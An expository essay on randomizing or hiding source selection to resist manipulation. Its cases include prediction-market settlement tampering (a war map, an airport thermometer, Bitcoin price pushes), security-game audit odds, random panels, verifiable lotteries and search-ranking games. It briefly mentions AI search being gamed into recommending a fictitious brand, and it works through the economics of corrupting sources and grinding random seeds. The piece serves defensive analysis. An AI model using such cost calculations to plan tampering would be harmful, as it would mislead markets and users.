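# Randomized and Hidden Source Selection as a Defense Against Manipulation

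## How manipulators learn to influence a system that chooses its sources

Source selection is the step where a system decides which pages, people, sensors or records to rely on. Search engines do this, as do AI chatbots that look things up before answering, polling firms that recruit panels, and auditors who choose which invoices to examine. When money or reputation depends on the output, some people will find it easier to change the sources than to earn a better result. A manipulator is someone who alters existing sources or creates new ones to move the output in their favor.

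Instead of trying to check every source for tampering, the operator of such a system can choose the sources, or the rule that scores them, at random. The operator can also keep the choice secret, which researchers call opacity, or limit how much anyone can learn by querying the system. These defenses make it harder for manipulators to know which source to corrupt and how, but they don't make the sources more accurate. Researchers have yet to establish how much harder they make manipulation.

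### Pages, answers and bets

For each query, a search engine scores the pages in its index on signals such as their wording and the links that point to them, then lists the best. A shop that climbs from tenth place to second gets more customers. Google keeps most of its formula secret, but the shop can check its own position as often as it likes. An AI system that answers from the web runs searches, fetches a handful of pages and composes one answer from them, a method engineers call retrieval-augmented answering. Because the system uses so few pages, each one has a large influence on the answer. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has recommended a deodorant brand that a researcher made up.

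The simplest case is a prediction-market contract. On exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi, traders buy a claim that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. The contract often names the source that will settle it, such as a particular map or thermometer, so anyone can see which source to manipulate and how much money doing so could make them.

In November 2025 Polymarket ran a contract on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the 15th. The source was the online war map of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Under Polymarket's published rules, red shading on any part of one intersection by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time settled the contract as a yes, even if Russia later lost control. A brief error on the map could therefore settle the contract, and one did appear. The institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025)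 describes an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of November 15–16, which was gone before work began the next day.

Traders had put $1.3 million into the contract, and a few stood to make as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. The outlet also cites an unnamed source who indicated that the institute had fired a map researcher. The institute has not confirmed this, and nobody has publicly proved who made the edit or why. The time of the edit is also uncertain. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* dates the red shading to just before 10:48 UTC on November 15, many hours before the night the institute describes. The institute, which objects to anyone settling bets with its maps, now posts a note on the map when the day's changes are final,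 but this helps only if a contract's rules require waiting for the note.

Polymarket settled bets on Paris's daily high temperature using a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, which belongs to the French forecasting office, Météo-France. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6, 2026, and by 5°C on the evening of April 15, and that each jump set the day's high. On the 15th, the recorded temperature rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in twelve minutes. One trader made a profit of $21,398 on a $119 bet because of that spike, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). NPR also cites an analysis by the firm Bubblemaps, which found that no other station in the area recorded the spike and that the bet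 was 20 times the trader's usual size. Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police. The widely repeated story that someone used a hair dryer is a guess from online forums, and the tampering itself is strongly suspected but has not been tested in court.

Polymarket let the settled contracts stand, as Mealha (2026) noted in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*, and from April 19 it used a sensor at Le Bourget, another Paris airport. Anyone able to warm the first thermometer can find the new one by reading the contract. In August 2026, Kalshi instead agreed to verify some of its weather contracts with data from The Weather Company. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, described weather markets as much harder to insider-trade because people have so little control over the weather. That may well be right about insider trading, but tampering requires control only of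 the weather record.

### The probe-and-adjust loop

A probe is a query or trial change that someone makes to learn how the system responds. For example, the shop owner from earlier searches for "running shoes", finds her page in tenth place, rewrites the title, waits for the search engine to read the page again, and searches once more. If the page rose, she keeps the change and tries another like it; otherwise, she undoes it. She is an adaptive manipulator, someone who uses the results of earlier probes to choose the next move. She does not need to understand the ranking formula as long as she gets feedback and enough tries. She stops when the likely gain from another round is no longer worth the effort.

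The loop also works on people. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh on March 10, hurting no one. Traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the contract's rules an intercepted missile did not count. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes the attempts to make him change his report. The first was a polite email asking him to say that the object was an interceptor fragment, not a missile. He answered that the footage showed a warhead exploding. He then received more requests under other names and on other platforms, followed by a fake screenshot of a reply in which he appeared to agree. A bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading him. By Sunday someone was sending him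 threats with countdowns and claiming that the report would cost the sender's side $900,000. The Washington Post (2026) reviewed one of the threats.

Each time Fabian refused, the bettors learned which method had failed, and a harsher one followed. It is unclear from his account whether a single group did all this or several people acted separately. He did not change the report, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts. But the early attempts took almost no money or effort, because emails are free and the bettors already knew whose report they needed to change.

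### When an attack pays

A simple inequality puts these cases on one scale. An attack pays when

chance of success × gain > cost of probing + cost of altering sources.

The chance of success means how much manipulation raises the chance of the desired outcome, since a bettor who would have won anyway gains nothing by cheating. The downsides include the time and money spent and the risk of punishment.

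The gain in the Paris case was about $21,400. Suppose, for illustration, that warming the thermometer costs $5,000, counting the risk of prosecution. The contract names the station, so the manipulator spends nothing on probing, and even a one-in-four chance of success makes the attack worthwhile. If Polymarket instead drew the station by lot from ten after the day was over, warming one thermometer would succeed one time in ten. The expected gain would be $2,140, less than the $5,000 cost. Warming all ten would guarantee success but cost $50,000. Either way, the manipulator would need a prize of $50,000 to break even, compared with $5,000 when the station is named and success is certain.

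The lottery therefore lowers the chance of success, which in this example makes the attack ten times as expensive. A manipulator can still attack and compensate by betting more, but only as much as other traders will bet against them. The two suspect Paris contracts together drew roughly $1.4 million.

Secrecy lowers an attacker's chance of success and raises the cost of probing. If Polymarket permanently picked one of the ten stations and told nobody, a first-time attacker would have the same one-in-ten chance of targeting the right station as under a daily random draw, or would have to pay to find out which it was. But because the results are public, anyone could compare the official high with the ten stations' records after each contract and rule out those that didn't match. Soon only one station would remain. A new random draw each day prevents this, because past results don't reveal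 which station will be drawn next.

Query limits make probing harder by capping the number of tries per account, delaying results or charging a fee. A manipulator's query budget is the number of probes they can make before someone stops them or they run out of money. A small budget also lowers their chance of success, because they have to act on a less accurate guess. Limits don't help when manipulators already know which source to target, as did the bettors who wanted a different map, temperature or news report.

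That leaves the cost of altering a source, which rules of another kind can raise directly. The best-measured example comes from Bitcoin. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window no lower than it began. The settlement price drew on many exchanges: several firms each averaged trades across venues, and a network of computers took the middle value. A manipulator would seem to have to move all those exchanges at once. But traders who profit from price gaps keep the exchanges within a few hundredths of a percent of each other, so a burst of buying on the largest one, Binance, could carry the combined price across the line. Ten sources that follow one another are, for a manipulator, close to a single source. (The thermometer lottery multiplied the cost by ten only because warming one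 thermometer leaves the other nine alone.)

After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance in the last ten seconds before each close rose by about 50%. When market prices implied a 90 to 100% chance for one side just before the close, that side normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when an unusually large late push ran against it. By the paper's count, 821 wallets took $8.2 million over two months from the windows with such pushes.

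On August 7 Polymarket began settling on an average over time, and from August 14 that average covered the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. The wallets that Dai and colleagues flagged in the 79 days before the switch had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows, but they made only $8,000 over an equally long period afterward. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because the method picks out wallets by their profits and lucky traders stop being lucky. The firmer evidence is that late pushes against the favorite no longer won any more often than the underdog does in normal windows. Manipulators could still spread their buying over the whole minute, but Dai and colleagues found no signs that they had begun to, apparently because it was no longer worth the money.

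### Lotteries, commitment and who moves first

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a random choice with a stated probability for each option. Drawing one of ten weather stations by lottery is a mixed strategy, and so is a tax office's plan to audit 5% of small returns and 20% of large ones. Commitment means binding oneself in advance to a strategy, possibly a random one, that the other side can observe. A Stackelberg game is one in which one side commits first and the other observes the commitment and responds. It is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analyzed markets with a leading firm in 1934.

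In such a game, an operator who publishes a selection rule moves first, and the manipulator responds. Moving first is a disadvantage if the rule names a fixed station, because the manipulator then knows which one to target, but a lottery reveals only the odds. The announced odds must be credible, however. If an exchange announces an even draw among ten stations but uses the convenient one nine days out of ten, adaptive manipulators will work out the real odds from the results.

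Manipulators can randomize as well. In Dai and colleagues' model, the manipulator decides before trading begins how often she will enter the market. The dealers who quote prices observe that frequency but cannot tell her orders from an ordinary buyer's. The more likely they think it is that a late purchase is hers, the less they move their prices in response, and the less effective her manipulation is. She therefore chooses the frequency that earns her the most in total. Real manipulators do not announce this frequency, but Dai and colleagues argue that dealers can learn it because a new contract opens every five minutes around the clock, so they see the same game hundreds of times a day. Given enough queries, people can likewise estimate the odds of an operator's lottery even if nobody has published them, which is one reason to design a lottery that still works when the odds are known.

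### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case against obscurity

Cryptographers reached that conclusion long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The design of a cipher machine is hard to keep secret because many people have to know how it works, and some of them change jobs or lose documents. A new design takes years, whereas a clerk can replace a leaked key in minutes.

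Security engineers use the principle to argue against "security through obscurity", which means relying on attackers not knowing the design. For source selection, the principle favors lotteries over secret rules. The draw in a lottery is something like a key, because the operator can publish the list of stations and the odds, withhold the result until it is too late to act on, and draw again the next day. A secret ranking formula can't be replaced so easily. Employees know it, every output reveals a little of it, and once it leaks the operator has to design another. If the Myrnohrad edit came from inside the institute, as the reporting suggests, the attacker had ordinary access to the source, and hiding information from the public does little to stop insiders.

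But the objection is weaker here than in cryptography, where a good cipher makes attacks impractical and hiding its design adds almost nothing. No known way of ranking web pages is that secure, and an operator without a strong defense may reasonably use a weak one. By the cost test, a secret stops an attack with an expected profit of $800 if it adds $1,000 to the attack's cost. Secrecy becomes a problem when the operator assumes it will last and has no other defense.

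Some operators may not be allowed to keep their sources secret. In March 2026, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates prediction markets in the United States, issued an advisory on contracts that come in many versions. According to the text quoted by InGame, they expected exchanges to identify the specific data sources that would settle such contracts and to assess how well those sources resist manipulation. An exchange that names ten stations and a public procedure for drawing one would arguably meet that expectation, but one that keeps its thermometer secret would not. The Paris bets were outside American regulation because they ran on Polymarket's overseas exchange.

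## Drawing sources at random: what an announced lottery achieves

An even draw among ten weather stations makes sense because a bettor gains the same amount by warming any one of them. Most sources are not equally valuable to a manipulator. One review in a national newspaper may sell more shoes than a hundred blog posts, so an operator who has time to check only a few sources must decide how often to check each. Game theorists call this a security game and can calculate exactly how likely each source should be to be checked.

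### Setting the odds

In a security game, a defender has several targets and too few guards to cover them all, and an attacker picks one target to strike. What each side gains or loses depends only on which target the attacker picks and whether a guard is there. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, write the defender's plan as a list of coverage probabilities, one for each target. If a guard covers a target with probability c, an attacker who strikes it can expect

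c × (payoff if covered) + (1 − c) × (payoff if uncovered).

This is a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker first learns the probabilities, for example by watching the guards for a few weeks, and then strikes where this sum is highest.

In source selection, audits serve as guards. Suppose a manipulator can alter one of two sources, gaining 12 from the first or 6 from the second, but gains nothing if an audit catches her. The operator can audit only one source. If the operator always audits the first, the manipulator alters the second and gains 6. If the operator tosses a fair coin to choose which source to audit, the manipulator can expect 6 from altering the first and 3 from altering the second. She alters the first, so the coin toss is no better than the fixed audit.

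The operator does better by weighting the lottery. If p is the probability of auditing the first source, the manipulator expects 12(1 − p) from altering the first source and 6p from altering the second. Raising p lowers the first value and raises the second, so the best p makes them equal. Solving 12(1 − p) = 6p gives p = 2/3. Altering either source is then worth 4 to her, even if she knows the odds exactly. Any other p would make one of the sources worth more.

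An attack that costs 5 is therefore profitable against the fixed audit but not against the weighted lottery. Adding a fine widens the gap between the two. If the attacker must also pay 6 when the audit catches her, the best p is 0.6 and her expected gain falls to 1.2. With a fine above about 8.5, she loses money on average whichever source she picks.

All this assumes that she can alter only one source. If she can alter both and keep whatever the audit misses, her expected gain is 12(1 − p) + 6p. That is 8 under the two-thirds lottery but only 6 if the operator always audits the first source, so the lottery is the worse policy here. More generally, Korzhyk and colleagues proved that when the attacker can strike only one target, and guards can always cover fewer targets than their schedule allows, the best odds to announce are also sound against an attacker who hasn't seen them, so the defender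 doesn't need to know whether the attacker has been watching. This often fails when the attacker can strike several targets at once.

Ties are another weak point. A survey by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, *Stackelberg Security Games*, gives an example with four targets and two guards, in which the best coverage probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The attacker's expected payoff is zero for every target, so the attacker has no reason to prefer any of them. But the defender loses 0.5 on average if the first target is attacked, and about 4.7 if the fourth is. The standard theory assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor and picks the first.

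*Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that such ties are normal. For almost all payoffs, if the defender's best commitment involves randomizing, the attacker has another option that is equally good for the attacker but worse for the defender. The defender can shift the odds a little so that the attacker strictly prefers the less harmful target, but an attacker who makes small mistakes may still hit the other one. The problem disappears when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, but operators can't count on that. If the second source in the example also feeds medical advice, the operator should probably audit it more than one time in three, even though this makes the first source a little more profitable to attack.

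### Airport patrols and drunk drivers

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a security game since August 2007. A program called ARMOR takes estimates of what an attack on each target would be worth, solves the game, and draws a schedule for road checkpoints and for dog patrols in the eight terminals. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) report in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* that the police previously ran one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating sequence, so a patient observer could predict the next location.

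Most of the evidence for ARMOR comes from its own model. Under that model's payoffs, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protect the terminals better than six placed by an even lottery, as the fair-coin example showed on a smaller scale. Taylor and colleagues also report laboratory games in which paid volunteers chose where to steal pirates' gold. The defender did better with ARMOR's weighted odds than with even odds in every version they tested, including those that hid the odds from the volunteers.

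In January 2009, police at the real checkpoints found firearms in seven stops and made five arrests. These results are hard to interpret because there is no published count for the old checkpoints, and the police had meanwhile received money to run more checkpoints. Taylor and colleagues had no effective measure of deterrence, which may be the main benefit, because nobody can count the attacks that people decided against. They also had no estimate of what the system cost.

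Drunk driving is easier to study because it leaves a record of crashes. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) describes a randomized trial with the police of Rajasthan, India. Some police stations kept their sobriety checkpoint on the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers, others rotated it at random among the three most promising roads, and others ran no checkpoints. The rotating checkpoints cut night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while the fixed ones had no significant effect. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

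The pattern of arrests suggests that drivers learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints by taking another route. After the first two weeks, these checkpoints caught slightly fewer drunk drivers per night than the rotating ones, even though they were on the best road for catching them. The more often police had checked a fixed spot, the fewer drunk drivers they caught there. This is the best field evidence that unpredictability itself matters, since the police did the same work in both groups. The benefit of rotating depends on how fast people learn. If drivers had been slower to notice, the police would have done better to stay on the busiest road. In the researchers' model, the best share of checkpoints to put on that road is 35% for a one-time campaign, but 75% if crackdowns became a regular event whose pattern everyone knew.

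### Random panels

An audit lottery selects which sources to check. An operator can also draw the sources that the system will use, as in the weather-station example, and can draw several at once and combine their reports by vote.

Suppose the operator has 100 sources that each answer yes or no, draws five at random, and goes with the majority. A manipulator who has corrupted ten of the 100 needs at least three of hers among the five. There are 75,287,520 ways to draw the five, and 499,752 of them include three or more of her ten, so she wins about 0.66% of draws. If the operator instead always used the same five sources and everyone knew which, she could corrupt three of them and win every time.

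Suppose corrupting a source costs an attacker $1,000. She breaks even when the prize equals her total cost divided by her chance of winning.

| Panel | Sources corrupted | Chance of a majority | Break-even prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and known five | 3 | 100% | $3,000 |
| Five drawn from 100 | 3 | 0.006% | $48.5 million |
| Five drawn from 100 | 10 | 0.66% | $1.5 million |
| Five drawn from 100 | 30 | 15.8% | $190,000 |
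| Five drawn from 100 | 50 | 50% | $100,000 |
| Five drawn from 100 | 72 | 86.8% | $83,000 |
| Five drawn from 100 | 98 | 100% | $98,000 |

Her best plan is to corrupt about 72 sources, which pays if the prize is above $83,000. The lottery therefore makes the attack nearly 28 times as expensive, a much smaller increase than one might expect from the 0.66% figure. Because large attacks on a random panel can still succeed, even though small ones are hopeless, the lottery works best when something else, such as the risk of discovery, keeps a manipulator from reaching most of the pool.

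The arithmetic also assumes that the 100 sources are independent. If 40 of them copy the same news agency, corrupting one agency report gives the attacker 40 votes and a 31% chance of winning. Joining the pool must also be hard. If she can add 100 fake sources to the 100 honest ones, she wins half the draws without corrupting anybody. A new page on the open web costs almost nothing to create, so an operator there needs some admission test before a lottery is worth holding.

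Averaging gives much weaker protection than voting. Suppose the 100 sources are thermometers, the manipulator has warmed ten of them by 5°C, and the operator averages five at random. On average, one reading in ten is hers, so the expected error is 0.5°C, the same as if the operator averaged all 100. Her expected influence is proportional to the share of sources she has corrupted, whatever the panel's size. The lottery still helps compared with a known panel of five, where warming three thermometers would move the average by 3°C. But she doesn't need to control a minimum number of the panel's thermometers to affect the average, and about 42% of panels would contain at least one of hers. If she can push her readings as far as she likes, one may be enough. Taking the median, the middle one of the five readings, restores a threshold, because she then has to control three of the five to put the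 result wherever she wants.

### One decision or millions of answers

A manipulator's 0.66% chance of success matters differently to an election auditor than to a search engine. If a manipulator can reach only ten of the 100 sources and wants to sway a single decision, such as which of two firms gets a contract worth $1 million to her, she spends $10,000 for an expected return of about $6,600. She loses the whole $10,000 more than 99 times in 100.

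Now suppose the target is a shopping assistant that gives ten million answers a year and draws a new panel for each one. She can expect to control about 66,000 of them. If each is worth a dollar to her, the same $10,000 brings in $66,000.

Part of the difference is that more money is at stake, $10 million instead of $1 million, while the cost of corrupting ten sources hasn't changed. The rest comes from lower risk, since a single draw forces her to gamble, but over millions of draws the luck evens out and her income becomes predictable. She can also start with a few sources, see what they earn, and buy more. A manipulator who can trigger a new draw whenever she dislikes the result gets much the same advantage, even when there is only one decision to sway.

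Someone who makes one decision can reasonably ignore a 0.66% risk, but the operator of a service that gives ten million answers can be practically certain that tens of thousands will be manipulated. That is far fewer than the ten million the manipulator would control with a known panel. It may be tolerable for deodorant recommendations, but it probably isn't for advice about drug doses. Drawing one panel a day and using it for everyone would not lower the average number of manipulated answers, but would concentrate them on two or three days a year, when the manipulator would control every answer.

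### The price of weaker sources

The larger the pool for a lottery, the further down the list of good sources the operator has to go. Suppose sources err independently and the best five are each right 95% of the time. Their majority is wrong only 0.12% of the time. If the average source in the pool of 100 is right 80% of the time, the majority of a random panel of five is wrong 5.8% of the time, even without manipulation. To guard against manipulation, the operator has accepted about 50 times as many honest mistakes as the best five would make.

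On these numbers, the lottery is worth it only if manipulators would otherwise corrupt more than about one decision in eighteen. That much manipulation is plausible for a heavily bet contract or a lucrative search term. But nobody is trying to manipulate the answers to most search engine questions, and for those the random panel makes the answer worse. A better pool of sources lowers the threshold. With sources that are right 90% of the time, the error rate is 0.86%, and the lottery is worth it if manipulators would otherwise corrupt more than about one decision in 135.

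An operator can also draw from only the best 20 sources instead of all 100. This would keep most of the quality, but one of the manipulator's ten corrupted sources would then be drawn half the time. Weighted odds are a compromise, since the best sources can appear more often than the rest as long as none is certain to appear. The security game again implies that the odds should depend on what each source is worth.

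### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The most cited field evidence for random assignment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there that are likely to pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly report from an outside environmental auditor. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking the measurements. Some auditors were therefore presumably making up the numbers. Auditors put 7% of particulate readings from boiler chimneys above the legal limit, but when independent engineers went back to the same plants, 59% of their readings were above it.

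The researchers and the state's pollution board ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings it would be.
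- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining. The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with the 14% that engineers found there.

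Not all of this can be credited to randomness, because the experiment introduced the changes as a package, and Duflo and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements will still invent them, and rechecks do little if an auditor can earn repeat business by being lenient. They also found evidence, though not from the randomized comparison, that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

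The package contained two different kinds of lottery. The random rechecks were a small security game, in which auditors knew the odds but not which of their readings the engineers would repeat. The random assignment of auditors took the choice away from the plants, which cared about the result, so they could no longer shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. An operator could get the same benefit without randomness by having a neutral official choose the auditors, as long as nobody could bribe the official. Random assignment didn't keep the auditor's identity secret, because each plant soon met its auditor and could have tried to bribe him.

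Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial, software now makes the draw, so neither auditors nor regulators can decide who audits whom. The system therefore requires trust in the software and whoever runs it, instead of in the official.

### Draws that anyone can check

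A manipulator who can't corrupt enough sources may try to rig the draw instead. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, say that a lottery of this kind should be unpredictable, so that nobody knows the winner beforehand, and verifiable, so that everyone can confirm afterward that nobody rigged it. If an operator only announces "we drew station 4", the draw may be unpredictable, but others can't verify it.

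The simplest method that meets both is commit-and-reveal. The operator picks a long random number and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the number, and nobody can find another number that matches it. After the event, the operator publishes the number, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint and work out which source it selects. This stops the operator from changing the draw after publishing the fingerprint, but the operator can still try numbers beforehand until one selects a convenient source.

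The usual fix is to have several parties each commit to a number and then combine the numbers. Suppose three parties commit to 37, 82 and 5 in a draw among ten stations. (Real numbers would be much longer.) The sum is 124, and its last digit selects station 4. If even one party chose at random and kept its number secret, the others could not have steered the result.

But one party has to reveal last. If that is the party with the 5, it has already seen 37 and 82 and knows that revealing its number will select station 4. If it claims a computer failure instead and the rules say to go on without it, the sum is 119 and the draw selects station 9. The last party can therefore choose between two outcomes. If it has warmed one station in ten, its chance of getting a warmed station selected rises from 10% to 19%. One remedy is a deposit that a party forfeits by staying silent. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025)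 proposes randomizing the order of the reveals, which makes it harder for a party to ensure it goes last.

Another method, the verifiable random function, removes most of this choice. It uses a secret key to calculate a result from a public number, called the seed. The result looks random to everyone except the key holder, and it comes with a proof that the holder calculated it correctly. Each key gives only one valid result per seed, so the holder can't choose a better one.

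The cryptocurrency Algorand uses verifiable random functions to decide who runs its ledger. In each round, every account privately computes its result from the current seed. An account whose result falls below a threshold joins the committee that votes on the next block of transactions, and the account with the lowest result becomes the leader, who proposes the block. The more coins an account holds, the better its chances, so splitting money among many fake accounts gains nothing. Unlike an announced lottery, this system keeps the choice hidden even after the draw. Only the winners know they have won until they publish their proofs, so a briber doesn't know whom to approach.

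The winning leader's result then becomes the seed for the next round. The design paper, *Algorand* (2016), argues that an attacker can't predict the seed several rounds ahead, because an honest leader will almost certainly be chosen in between and the attacker can't forge that leader's signature. An attacker can still withhold results. For example, if she holds the three lowest results in a round, she can work out which would give her the best chance in the next round and publish only that one.

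*Computing Optimal Manipulations in Cryptographic Self-Selection Proof-of-Stake Protocols* (Ferreira, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much this helps an attacker in Algorand's original design. An attacker with 10% of the coins can lead at most 10.15% of rounds, even if she sees everyone else's results before publishing her own. Earlier work had shown only that the figure was below 21.12%. *Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (2024) proves that an onlooker who sees only the sequence of seeds can tell profitable cheating from honest accounts that are sometimes offline.

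The cryptocurrency Ethereum generates randomness by a method similar to commit-and-reveal. It divides time into periods of 32 slots. In each slot, one participant proposes a block and mixes a signature into a shared random value, and the value at the end of a period determines who will propose blocks in a later one. A participant can't choose her signature, but she can skip her turn and lose the reward for it. If she holds the last two slots of a period, she can publish both blocks, either one or neither, and so choose among four random values. With the last k slots, she can choose among 2^k. Alpturer and Weinberg computed that the best strategy gives a participant with 10% of the staked coins 10.19% of the blocks, and a participant with 20% of the coins 20.68%.

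These gains are small because the lottery hands out thousands of prizes of similar value and skipping a turn forfeits one of them. Selecting sources for a single valuable decision is more vulnerable. With the panel of five drawn from 100 sources, ten of them corrupted, a manipulator who can choose among four random values raises her chance of a majority from 0.66% to 2.6%. If she controls the last ten contributions to the seed, she can choose among 1,024 values, and at least one will give her a majority about 99.9% of the time. Corrupting the seed could be much cheaper than corrupting 72 sources.

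The size of the prize matters for Ethereum too. In *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) modeled rewards that depend on which blocks a participant gets. One model gives a large bonus for five blocks in a row, because someone who controls them could distort a price feed that other contracts rely on. With the best manipulation strategy, a participant with 30% of the coins then earns about 10% more than by playing honestly, compared with about 5% more when all blocks pay the same. The bonus is illustrative, and there is little sign so far that anyone systematically profits from such runs.

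Alpturer and colleagues also tested remedies and found that longer periods reduce the gain, and that a large enough penalty for skipping the last slots makes honest play the best strategy or nearly the best. An exchange that drew its weather stations this way could likewise require a deposit from everyone who contributes to the seed. The deposit would have to exceed what a contributor could win on the contract, which the exchange may not know because a contributor can bet through someone else's account.

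## Random ranking and random scoring rules

An operator can also randomize the rule that scores sources without changing the pool of sources. A search engine might randomly order two pages that score almost equally, and a bank might choose at random between two ways of assessing each loan application. Researchers studying such rules have to consider how publishers and applicants respond, because a rule that picks well from existing pages can still encourage people to write worse ones.

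### Why ranking by relevance can backfire

Most search engines build on the probability ranking principle, which dates from 1977 and ranks pages by how likely they are to be relevant to the query. This would usually serve searchers best if pages never changed, but publishers rewrite their pages to move up. In *Competitive Search*, Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) give the example of a page that covers a common topic and one that appears nowhere else. If the page ranks badly for the common topic, its publisher may delete the rare material to make the page more focused. The page then rises, but nobody can find the rare information any more. They also describe ranking contests that researchers ran with students, in which the content became less varied.

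*A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) models competition between publishers as a game. Each publisher decides what to write about, and queries then arrive in known proportions. A publisher earns a payoff only when her page ranks first for a query it answers. That payoff equals the searcher's benefit, so the publishers' total payoff also measures how well the search engine serves its users.

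This game is in equilibrium when no publisher can gain by changing only her own page. Ben Basat and colleagues compare ranking rules by their price of anarchy, which is the best achievable total benefit divided by the benefit in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that competition does no harm, and a value of 2 means that users can lose half of the possible benefit.

Suppose there are two publishers, and two-thirds of queries are about running shoes and one-third about shoe repair. Each page can cover only one topic. If both publishers write about running shoes, they split those queries and earn 1/3 each. A publisher who switched to repair would get all the repair queries, also worth 1/3, so neither gains by switching. The third of searchers who want shoe repair find nothing, so the total benefit is 2/3. It would have been 1 if the publishers had divided the topics between them, so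 the price of anarchy is 1.5.

No ranking rule can fix this while each page covers a single topic, because a publisher who switches to repair can earn at most the third of queries about repair. Randomness becomes useful when a page can cover both topics. Suppose such a page is worth 0.9 to a searcher interested in either topic, because the searcher has to skip the other half. Under the probability ranking principle, it loses every running-shoe query to a page that covers only running shoes, so it earns 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. This is slightly less than the 1/3 from writing only about running shoes, so both publishers still ignore repair.

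Now suppose the search engine puts the combined page first for 29% of running-shoe queries. Its publisher earns 0.9 × (1/3 + 0.29 × 2/3), or about 0.47, so it does better by covering both topics than by covering one. The other publisher also earns about 0.47, because she now gets 71% of the running-shoe queries instead of half. People looking for running shoes get slightly worse results, worth 0.97 on average instead of 1, but people looking for repairs get a page worth 0.9 instead of nothing. The total rises from 0.67 to 0.95. In another, slightly worse equilibrium, each publisher chooses at random between the two kinds of page and the total is 0.91, so the price of anarchy is about 1.1.

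This depends on readers not minding a combined page much. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that if a combined page is worth at most a third as much as a focused page, no ranking rule can improve on 1.5 for these queries.

### When some publishers write better than others

Suppose that running shoes and hiking boots attract equally many queries, and that each page again covers one topic. Publisher A's page would be worth 1.00 on running shoes or 0.99 on boots. Publisher B's would be worth 0.98 on running shoes and almost nothing on boots. If the search engine always ranks the better page first, A writes about running shoes, B's page never appears on top, and the total benefit is 1.00. If A had written about boots and B about running shoes, the total would have been 1.97. Ben Basat and colleagues use cases like this to show that the price of anarchy under the principle can come arbitrarily close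 to 2, and they prove that it cannot exceed 2.

They propose tossing a fair coin whenever two pages on the same topic are close in quality, meaning the weaker is at least about 68.2% as good as the better one. In the example, A would then win only half of the running-shoe queries, worth 0.50 to her, so she writes about boots instead and earns 0.99. That leaves running shoes to B and brings the total to 1.97. With two publishers, the coin toss keeps the price of anarchy at or below 1.683, whatever their qualities.

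The improvement from 2 to 1.683 is modest, but further gains are limited because any "fair" ranking function has a price of anarchy of at least 4/3. Ben Basat and colleagues call a function fair if it judges pages only by their quality on the topic of the query. Without this restriction, the search engine could assign each publisher a topic and give a low rank to anyone who wrote about something else. The bound comes from the case where two publishers are equally good at the same two topics, because a fair function cannot steer them to different ones.

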